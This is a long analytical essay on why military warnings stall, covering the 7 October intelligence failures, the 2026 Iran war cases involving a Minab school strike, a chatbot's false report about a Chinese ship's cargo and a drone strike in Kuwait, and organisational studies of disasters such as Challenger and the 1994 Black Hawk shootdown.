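Issacharoff, as summarised by صدى البلد, describes an email from about 2 a.m. on 7 October reporting that Ayman Siam, who commanded Hamas's rocket forces, had switched to emergency procedures. Southern Command's duty intelligence officer had asked to be told directly of any change in Siam's status. Someone instead sent the information by internal email to the Gaza Division's intelligence staff. The operations room was quiet at that hour, and nobody looked at it.

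The two accounts give different dates and describe the contents differently, so they may refer to one email or two. Both describe the third failure, a lost alert, because no one read the message. A phone call, or a rule that the sender must keep trying until someone replies, would have addressed that directly.

It is harder to tell how much the message would have changed. The similar warning in August had led to a high alert when nothing else seemed wrong. The October message would have arrived alongside signs from the SIM cards and Deif's bunker, which should have made it more convincing. But officers who had already explained away those signs could have decided that Siam, too, feared assassination.

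### Rival explanations

The army and the Turgeman team put much of the blame on a fixed belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war. Israel National News reports that the six causes the team identified included this mistaken view of Hamas, the neglect of Jericho Wall and poor decisions during the night, but not a lack of information. In *הבעיה לא הייתה במודיעין* (כהן, 2026), retired general Gershon Hacohen argues that alerts achieve nothing when the underlying concept is wrong, and that more intelligence would not have changed the outcome.

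This explains why nobody prepared for thousands of attackers, but not why the army failed to prepare for a few dozen. At midnight Finkelman and Colonel A. were already considering a small raid as one of three possibilities. On another night in 2023, the division commander, General Avi Rosenfeld, had put his whole sector on high alert and sent out commandos, helicopters and drones for an expected attack that never came. A commander who believed Hamas was deterred could still respond to signs of a raid. Ilnai suggests that in October Rosenfeld relied on Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, which gave him no warning to act on.

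Others blame too much faith in technology. General Roni Numa, who heads the army's review of how it handled Jericho Wall, first spoke publicly about the subject in July 2026. According to Israel National News, he was shocked that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) also lists trusting technology over cultural understanding among the failures that 2023 shared with 1973. One of Ilnai's sources estimates that 98% of the intelligence reports reaching Southern Command came from Unit 8200, and another says officers who grew up with signals intelligence ignored the lookouts.

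Yet the army's investigation found large gaps in this technical collection, and even a skilled listener can't interpret a conversation that nobody has intercepted. Officers seem to have relied on Unit 8200 without fully understanding which parts of Hamas it had stopped following, which would have been dangerous with human listeners too.

Rank probably mattered in V.'s case. The people who insisted the plan was real were junior, and people who knew the intelligence officers of the command and the division described both as resistant to other views. The evidence that gender mattered is weaker. V. and the lookouts were women whose warnings had no effect, but Ilnai's sources attribute the treatment of the lookouts' reports to priorities and organisational culture. Showing that gender made a difference would require comparing how similar reports from men were received. If Rosenfeld saw the trucks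 and still thought them harmless, a male lookout might not have persuaded him either.

Political direction could have influenced the army's assumptions as well as its deployments. Issacharoff points to an understanding reached on 29 September through Egypt and Qatar, in which Israel offered economic concessions and Hamas ended violent protests at the fence. He argues that Netanyahu wanted quiet in Gaza so he could concentrate on Iran and on relations with Saudi Arabia. On 5 October the army moved two commando companies from the Gaza area to the West Bank because of tensions there. These choices help explain why so few soldiers were at the border, but they don't explain why nobody opened the email.

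The army's inquiries cover only the military, so they can't settle whether the prime minister properly used his authority to oversee intelligence, a question Ben-Zur (2026) raises in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*. In a poll reported by the German broadcaster DW in early 2025, 58% of respondents wanted a state commission of inquiry and only 6% thought the military one was enough. By late November 2026 the government had still not set up a state commission. Numa's review may at least explain how the army handled the invasion plan. According to its preliminary findings, which العربي الجديد's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* relays from Israel's public broadcaster, the failure spanned the terms of three chiefs of staff and stemmed more from interpretation than from missing information.

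Finally, Hamas worked to make its preparations look ordinary. The protests at the fence let its operatives plant explosives and watch how Israeli troops responded. On 6 October the border was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer said he had nothing to put in his daily report, and the recent understanding gave Israelis a reassuring explanation for the calm. Hamas also told most fighters about the attack so late that no warning method could work if it relied on them behaving differently beforehand.

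The deception may have affected the records that officers used to judge the SIM cards. Investigators later found that Hamas had come close to carrying out its plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence had not noticed. If Hamas activated SIM cards on those occasions too, some of the "harmless" activations in the records were preparations for attacks that Hamas called off.

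## The 2026 Iran war: a lost note about a school and a false report about a ship

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American staffs planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, and some analysts were using chatbots for intelligence work. Reporters have since described two failures. An analyst's note that a site in Iran had changed never reached the people choosing targets, and missiles destroyed the school that stood there. Later that spring, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Most public information about either case comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. Outsiders can't yet check it against official records, as they can with the Phoenix memo.

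### The analyst's remark

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. In an assessment last updated on 8 October, Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children, none older than 13. Minab's prosecutor had given a total of 156 in April, replacing an earlier Iranian figure of 168.

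The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation from September that used commercial satellite pictures to work out when the school was separated from the base. Builders had apparently finished the dividing walls and separate entrances by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

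An American analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital intelligence tool, reportedly in 2019. This detail comes from *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times based on anonymous sources. The tool was not linked to the official database that staffs use to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. The New York Times had already reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

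The wording of the remark matters because "this site has changed" is a reason to look again, while "this is a school" should take a building off a target list. Until the remark is public, outsiders can't tell how plain it was. Either way, it wasn't a warning in Proctor's strict sense, because the analyst had not addressed it to anyone with the authority to act. Going by the reported facts, the remark got lost in the chain before anyone had a chance to dismiss it.

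### MIDB and MARS

The remark never reached the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. Pentagon doctrine treats the MIDB as the authoritative record of foreign installations, forces and population centres, and it holds the national lists of targets and of places that American forces must not strike. A correction made in another system therefore has no effect on targeting until someone enters it in the MIDB.

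In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the database, is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which should automate more of the updating. The move is years behind schedule, and the military now uses both systems. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, after the strike, still lists MIDB as the authority.

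The disconnected tool was not unusual. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database, and that this still makes coordination difficult. Target records can also be very old. A former senior intelligence official recalled target data on Syria in the mid-2010s that was 10 or 20 years out of date. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff began updating several thousand targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year.

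Errors in military records can lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. TRT World compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

### The later reviews

Staff reviewed the Minab building several more times after 2019, and nobody corrected the database. They may have missed the signs of a school, or seen them and left another note in the wrong place, or read the old entry without looking closely at a picture. Each failure would need a different remedy, and the public accounts don't show which happened.

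Old imagery may explain less than it first appears to. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that had not been updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019. But the commercial picture from 2018 already showed a playground. If both reports are right, the military's picture probably showed the school too, unless it was less clear or taken from a poor angle. In that case, staff would have needed to re-examine the picture they had more than to get a new one.

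Commanders have another chance to catch such errors. After a command assembles its target list, the commander may order target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the intelligence behind the targets. Reviewers consider new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly did vet targets beforehand. But vetting that relied on MIDB would have found no disagreement about this building, because the analyst who noticed the changes had recorded them elsewhere.

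According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders seem to have looked at the target, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If they all relied on the same entry, their agreement was little extra evidence that it was right, as with the reviewers who shared an error in the earlier model.

A web search might have identified the school. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, reports that the school's website had dozens of photos of its pupils. The school also appeared on Google Maps. Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have checked these sources, but Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from such a team reviewed the school site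 before the missiles were launched. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio, quotes another unnamed official who also said that only one person was left on the team.

### A thousand targets and the part Maven played

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff reportedly had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 candidate targets. If five teams worked sixteen hours a day for four days, each candidate would get about 19 minutes. That is long enough to search for a building online, but a reviewer would have to see a reason to search. The pace also can't explain why the record had been wrong for years before the rush.

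Maven combines satellite images, other intelligence and planning tools in one program. It can suggest targets, help rank them and match them with weapons. The Washington Post reported that the military used it to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. More detailed accounts describe a narrower role for Maven in the school strike. Staff entered the Minab site with other candidates, and the program recommended it as a target for the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. If so, the software gave a high priority to a site that people had already chosen.

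Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this or whether any of them handled the Minab target. If they worked only on other parts of the campaign, their belief would show a general risk but wouldn't help explain this strike.

### Bad data or too much trust

Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told Bloomberg of bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They think an AI system would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In The Intercept (2026), Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and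 civilian harm, also called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine, and an unnamed government official spoke of "colossal negligence".

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later told CBS that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and the likely cause was human error, though he added that people should wait for the final investigation. Sankar spoke on the record, unlike Bloomberg's sources, but he was defending a product his company sells to the Pentagon.

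Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, before the investigators submitted their report in April, so his sources couldn't have drawn on its final findings. His sources make a good case that people put the error into the record and left it there. The reported finding about Maven concerns why staff later failed to notice the error. Both accounts can be true if staff took the absence of a flag as a sign that someone or something had checked the record.

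Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records were dangerously out of date. Reviewers who believed Maven caught nine in ten such records would expect only two to remain among the targets it hadn't flagged. If Maven wasn't looking for stale records, all 20 would still be there. Suppose also that a ten-minute internet search always reveals the mistake. Reviewers would expect to search for about 83 hours to find one bad record, when it would really take about eight. Reviewers in a rush could easily decide to spend the time on something else.

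This is an omission error like the one in 1973, when Israeli leaders were reassured by listening devices that were mostly off. The Minab staff would have been relying on a check that did not exist. On this account, Palantir could be right that its software worked as designed, and the investigators could also be right that staff relied on it too much.

Palantir's response to the strike fits this account. It added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check some users had expected was missing or weaker before the strike, and that Minab wasn't the only bad entry, though it isn't an admission that the old version was defective.

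Still, this may not have been automation bias. The Belgrade bombing suggests that staff can trust a bad database even without a system like Maven. If Central Command's reviewers would have accepted the MIDB entry anyway, the expectation about Maven made little difference to this target. Maven could still have contributed by letting staff prepare so many strikes at once. With slower methods, commanders would have had to leave some sites for later, perhaps including this one, and staff would have had more time to notice the school.

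### What the unreleased investigation could settle

United Nations investigators reached a harsher conclusion in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports their finding that the failure to update and verify the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and State Department reject the findings.

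The claim about recklessness is hard to reconcile with reports that reviewers were highly confident in the military label, because people who are sure a building is military aren't consciously risking a strike on a school. But the military as an institution had reason to know its records were unreliable, since auditors had criticised MIDB six years earlier. Whether that amounts to awareness of the risk at this building is partly a legal question.

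The UN mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the decision didn't rest only on an old database entry, and the 2019 remark and the lack of an alert from Maven explain less than Bloomberg's sources suggest. A record of who nominated the target, and on what grounds, could show whether the United States relied on that intelligence.

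The Pentagon has not released such a record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. An official replied that the investigation was still under way.

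The elections passed, and as far as is known, the Pentagon had not released the findings as of 4 December. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a late-November newsletter, cites legal scholars who noted that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions meant to force the report's release. Officials' public summaries include the investigators' conclusions about Maven, but not how many people the investigators interviewed or whether those people had worked on the Minab target.

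### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the ship case, a machine did produce the false claim. CNN reported in September 2026 that the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report. Its account relies on four unnamed people. The Indian Express and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* both retell CNN's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

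According to CNN's sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as an intelligence report, which other military offices then received.

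Armed service members prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation began, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false", and another told CNN that it had "almost started a war". The second remark is that source's judgement of how China would have responded, but a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest instead.

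CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Torpey describes the error as a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, but it could also have misread a real item. Some industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses, and a human analyst might misread it too. An invented item should have been easier to catch, because anyone who compared the report with the manifest would have seen that the item wasn't listed.

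Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That plausibly describes the analyst, who acted on a wrong output, although nobody has said how often the chatbot had been right before. It fits the people preparing the boarding less well. If they thought they were reading a colleague's assessment, they were trusting the intelligence system as they normally would and had no reason to ask how reliable a chatbot was.

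### What the report format hid

Intelligence reports share a standard format so that a busy reader can find the main claim quickly. Until recently, the format was also rough evidence that a trained person had done some work, because writing each sentence gave them a reason to go back to the manifest and check whether it supported the claim. When the analyst used AI to write the report, it could look the same without anyone having made that second check.

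Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of the data behind it. Her point applies even more to the people who receive the report, because unlike the analyst, they haven't seen the original material.

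Suppose, for illustration, that one ship in a thousand on this route carries nuclear components, and that a trained analyst is 100 times more likely to report them when they are aboard than when they aren't. The analyst's report would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 9%. If a chatbot is only five times more likely to report them when they are aboard, its claim would raise the chance only to about 0.5%. A commander might send aircraft to watch the ship at 9% and do nothing at 0.5%, but can't tell the two claims apart if they arrive in the same format.

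Formatting can also remove doubt. A chatbot may first answer that an item "could be consistent with" some use, then drop the qualification when asked for a crisp report. It isn't known whether that happened here. The analyst may also have disclosed the use of AI in a line that nobody read. CNN reported that officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they took a closer look, which makes it more likely that the disclosure was missing or easy to overlook.

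When several offices repeat a report in their own products, a later reader may count one chatbot answer as several sources, much as the air-defence crews near Karbala counted two similar radars as independent. If each office had kept a reference to the original manifest with the claim, any of these readers could have checked it.

### The check that stopped the boarding

More experienced analysts reportedly caught the error by going back to the underlying information, so the case is evidence for human review as well as against careless use of AI. But Minab also had human reviewers, apparently many of them. The difference seems to be that someone compared the ship claim with the evidence it came from, while in the Minab case people kept consulting an entry that was itself wrong.

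It would be risky to rely on catching errors this late. Boarding a Chinese vessel is so rare and dangerous that someone senior will probably ask for the evidence. A false report that led only to more surveillance, or to another name on a list, might never get that scrutiny. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no count, so outsiders can't tell what share of them analysts catch. Some officials said AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, which leaves less time for checking.

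The preparations may have been reasonable. Like starting the bombers' engines in 1980, they were easy to reverse, and a real shipment might have got away if everyone had waited for certainty. But CNN's account is worrying because the check seems to have come near the end of the preparations, through luck or someone's initiative, although it could have started as soon as the report arrived.

Staff could also draw the wrong lesson from the ship case and start to doubt any report that involved AI, which may lead them to delay a true one. The case supports asking to see the manifest, which would help with true reports as much as with false ones.

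### Port Shuaiba: no alarm

On 1 March, the second day of the war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and wounded more than 30. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Army's heavily redacted investigation, reports that soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and went back to work. Radar had not detected the drone, and no machine raised an alert before it came through the roof of their headquarters about 20 minutes later.

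The fourth failure was that the radar gave no alert, and the "all clear" may have made it worse by turning the lack of an alert into a statement that the danger had passed. News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the findings told the Washington Post that a jet-powered Shahed drone had dived vertically onto the building. If the radars were poor at spotting such an attack, the lack of an alert was weak evidence that no other drone was coming. Soldiers couldn't stay in the bunkers indefinitely, but they could have gone back to work with their helmets on.

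People had also raised concerns before the attack. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived, filed a complaint with Congress on 13 November alleging that senior officers had ignored warnings and that the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones. Other soldiers said they had seen intelligence before the war placing the site on an Iranian target list. Army investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths, and that American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Commanders had moved the soldiers to the post from a nearby base to spread out American forces, and had judged that Iran would be less likely to attack a commercial port.

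The investigators' conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because some sworn statements in their own report describe shortcomings in the port's security. Ramsbottom may still be wrong about some of the warnings. A place on a target list means less if most American bases in the region were on it too, and the generals he named have not publicly given their side. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* quotes an unnamed official who said the investigation was meant to establish facts, and that establishing wrongdoing would have required a different approach. But the facts include when each warning arrived, who read it and what they decided. Without them, nobody can tell whether commanders dismissed the warnings, never received them, or weighed them and accepted the risk.

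## Organisational studies of why warnings stall

Inquiries can show which desk a warning reached, but they explain less well why capable people in very different organisations make similar mistakes. Sociologists and psychologists have looked for general explanations, mostly by studying civilian accidents.

A hypothetical alert makes these studies easier to compare. At 2 a.m., software reports that a dozen enemy missile launchers have left their garages. Its confidence is 60% because cloud hid part of the image. On its way to the commander, the alert could arrive late, be reworded, lose the 60% figure, or end up with nobody who feels responsible for it.

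### Information in separate offices

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, compared public inquiries into three British disasters in a 1976 article and studied many more in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters had an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about safety built up without anyone connecting them.

One of his cases was a rail crash at Hixon, in Staffordshire, in 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was moving slowly over a level crossing with new automatic barriers when an express train hit it, killing eleven people. The transporter needed about a minute to clear the tracks, but the warning lights came on only 24 seconds before a train arrived. The railway knew how short the warning was, and the haulage company knew its vehicle's speed. A notice told drivers of slow loads to phone the signalman,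 but neither the crew nor their police escort did so. The company had written to the railway after another of its vehicles got stuck on a similar crossing, and the railway had dismissed the letter.

This mechanism would leave nobody responsible for the launcher alert. Suppose the imagery desk reports the launchers, a logistics office sees fuel trucks moving, and a third office knows that the enemy has cancelled its autumn exercise. All three forward their information promptly, so the logs show no delay, but nobody has the job of combining it.

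Turner's idea is easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because most scattered facts that would look ominous together never lead to a disaster.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals should have closed. Engineers had found damaged seals after some flights since 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they concluded that the seals still had a safety margin, and NASA accepted the risk. New damage then seemed normal if it was not much worse than the last. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, so following them more strictly would not have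 saved the crew.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers objected that the evidence was weak, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument.

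The engineers had shown temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, which included warm days as well as cold ones. Adding the undamaged flights shows that all four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest launches would be less than 1 in 200.

Normalisation could weaken the launcher alert without delaying it. If launchers had left their garages eight times that year without firing, an officer might forward the alert within a minute as "routine movement", and the commander would never see the 60% or hear about the cloud. The officer's reasoning would be partly sound, because eight harmless outings are evidence that the ninth will be harmless too. The mistake is to treat each time nothing goes wrong as proof of a safety margin, or to compare each case only with the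 one before, as officers apparently did while the convoys along the Gaza fence grew.

Vaughan's explanation gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia accident is better evidence than the original case because the theory came first, though Vaughan worked with the investigators who applied it.

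### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect Kurdish refugees. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controls other aircraft, was watching from over Turkey and knew the Black Hawks were in the zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, cites an Air Force official who put the number of separate mistakes at over 130.

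The helicopter pilots landed at a town near the border, then told the AWACS crew they were leaving for "Lima", a code word for a city deep in the zone. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the controller who took the call did not know which place the word meant and did not look it up. Mountains later hid the helicopters from radar, and the letter H that marked them on the AWACS crew's screens disappeared.

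The lead F-15 pilot reported an unknown contact, and the AWACS crew replied that they had nothing there. When he reported it again, a controller confirmed radar returns at that location but did not mention that they might be friendly. The F-15s' electronic queries brought only a momentary friendly response. Each pilot made one fast pass, the lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Iraqi, and both pilots fired.

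The AWACS had meanwhile been picking up the helicopters' identification signals, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. In an opinion reprinted in GAO's report, the accident board's president wrote that four officers aboard had access to this information, but he found no evidence that any of them had noticed it.

Several people could have stopped the attack, but most had reason to think it was someone else's job or that someone had already done it.

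| Person | What the person knew or could do | Why no warning followed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for traffic to and from the zone | Had spoken to the helicopters | Thought they were still near the zone's edge |
| Controller for the zone itself | Was responsible for aircraft there, including the F-15s | Nobody had handed over the helicopters |
| Surveillance section | Had labelled the helicopters on the screens | Said it was responsible only for the area south of the zone |
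| Senior director | Supervised the controllers | Assumed the helicopters had landed |
| Airborne commander, an officer aboard the AWACS | Knew of the intercept and could stop it | Expected the pilots to ask him before attacking |
| F-15 wingman | Had seen the helicopters but not identified them | Said "tally two", which the lead pilot took as confirmation |
| Task force commander | Knew that F-16 pilots received helicopter schedules | Assumed that F-15 pilots received them too |

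Air Force regulations made the surveillance section responsible for unknown aircraft throughout the zone. Two experienced officers were aboard to help the new crew, which was flying together for the first time. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to query an H symbol that was no longer attached to any radar track. The senior director did not respond, and the computer removed the arrow after 60 seconds.

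He later defended dropping the H. Commanders on the ground could see the same picture, and he didn't want to show them a position that might be wrong. But the crew knew that friendly helicopters were somewhere in the area, and removing the H hid that along with the uncertain position. An officer who holds back the launcher alert until the cloud clears could likewise hide what is known along with what is uncertain.

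### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer and a victim of friendly fire, attributed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to "practical drift", his term for the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People adapt rules to make ordinary days easier, and the changes do no harm while units rarely depend on each other. When units do come to depend on each other, each expects the others to be following the original rules.

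AWACS crews, for example, did not usually hand helicopters over to the zone's controller, because helicopters seldom flew far into it. The Army pilots had permission to enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, but the F-15 pilots didn't know about this exception. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper than usual, and both arrangements became unsafe.

Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but dispute a detail, Snook's claim that a broken computer terminal was partly to blame for the failure to hand over the helicopters. They say controllers didn't normally hand helicopters over even when sitting side by side.

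Gradual drift explains the controllers' behaviour better than that of the pilots, who broke a rule days after a reminder of it. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the airborne commander on duty when he told them to break off an intercept, and some later asked whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations then told the F-15 representative that the airborne commander's word was final. GAO could not confirm that the wingman had attended that meeting, but officials said the incident was well known among the fighter pilots. The officials blamed poor discipline and rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only kill and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

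Drift from the written rule would delay the launcher alert. The rule might tell the night officer to phone the missile desk, but over the years both have come to rely on a shared log that the desk reads at 6 a.m. This saves many pointless calls, and nobody discovers the problem until an urgent alert is logged at 2 a.m. and goes unread for four hours.

A rule about phoning may not be enough either. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that the helicopter unit's commander phoned a staff colonel the night before the flight to tell him about it. Apparently neither the colonel nor his staff passed the details on to the F-15 or AWACS units.

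### Silence and rank

Employees often stay silent about problems at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled keeping an important concern from a superior at least once. Many feared that people would think badly of them, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing.

Such interviews show that silence is widespread but not how often it does harm. A hospital experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966 came closer to measuring this. A stranger phoned nurses, claimed to be a doctor and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the bottle. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. But when Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply.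 Deference to rank therefore seems to depend heavily on how well people know the subject and whether they can check with someone.

Rank also affects how subordinates word their warnings. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer phrased his doubt as a question, asking whether the other aircraft had cleared the runway, which let the captain dismiss it by saying yes. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

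An analyst who knows that the general thinks the enemy is bluffing may change "launchers have left their garages" to "possible vehicle movement". If the general expects war, the same analyst may not mention that cloud obscured the imagery. In both cases the alert misstates how certain the evidence is, and the general hears something close to what he already believed.

Rank doesn't explain the silence between the F-15 pilots, however. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, and the lead pilot was a captain. The captain may have been more willing to take "tally two" as confirmation because his commander said it, but a habit of clipped radio calls could have had the same effect.

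Counting reports is a poor way to measure how much staff leave unreported. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better-regarded leaders reported more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to admit them. Likewise, a headquarters whose junior staff report many doubtful alerts may be working better than one whose log shows none.

### Whether more safeguards help

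After the shootdown, the military took hundreds of corrective actions. Charles Perrow's work suggests that some of them could have caused new problems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in.

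Perrow built his argument on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. More than a hundred alarms sounded, and another would have added to what the operators had to interpret. They cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed.

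In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected their good safety record to count against Perrow but found many close calls, some of which began with a safeguard. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan later argued that extra guards may also do less because they rely on each other, as the two experienced officers aboard the AWACS may have done.

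A group at Berkeley including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck. When the pace rose, authority shifted from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor could halt flight operations. Crews also took small failures seriously. After a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson admitted losing a tool on deck, the crew sent aircraft to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and his superiors commended him the next day.

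In an organisation like this, the analyst who knows the launchers best would speak to the commander directly and mention the cloud, so little information would be lost. But it is hard to know who the expert is. Before the 1973 war, Israeli leaders deferred to the recognised experts on Egypt, the intelligence research staff. A deck crew also learns within seconds whether a landing was safe, but a warning staff gets no such feedback.

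La Porte objected that his group had described how such organisations work and never claimed that they could prevent every accident. But both schools can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a carrier has a serious accident, La Porte's school can say that the crew had lost the right habits. The other school can say that a complex system that has run safely for decades was lucky, or less tightly coupled than it looked.

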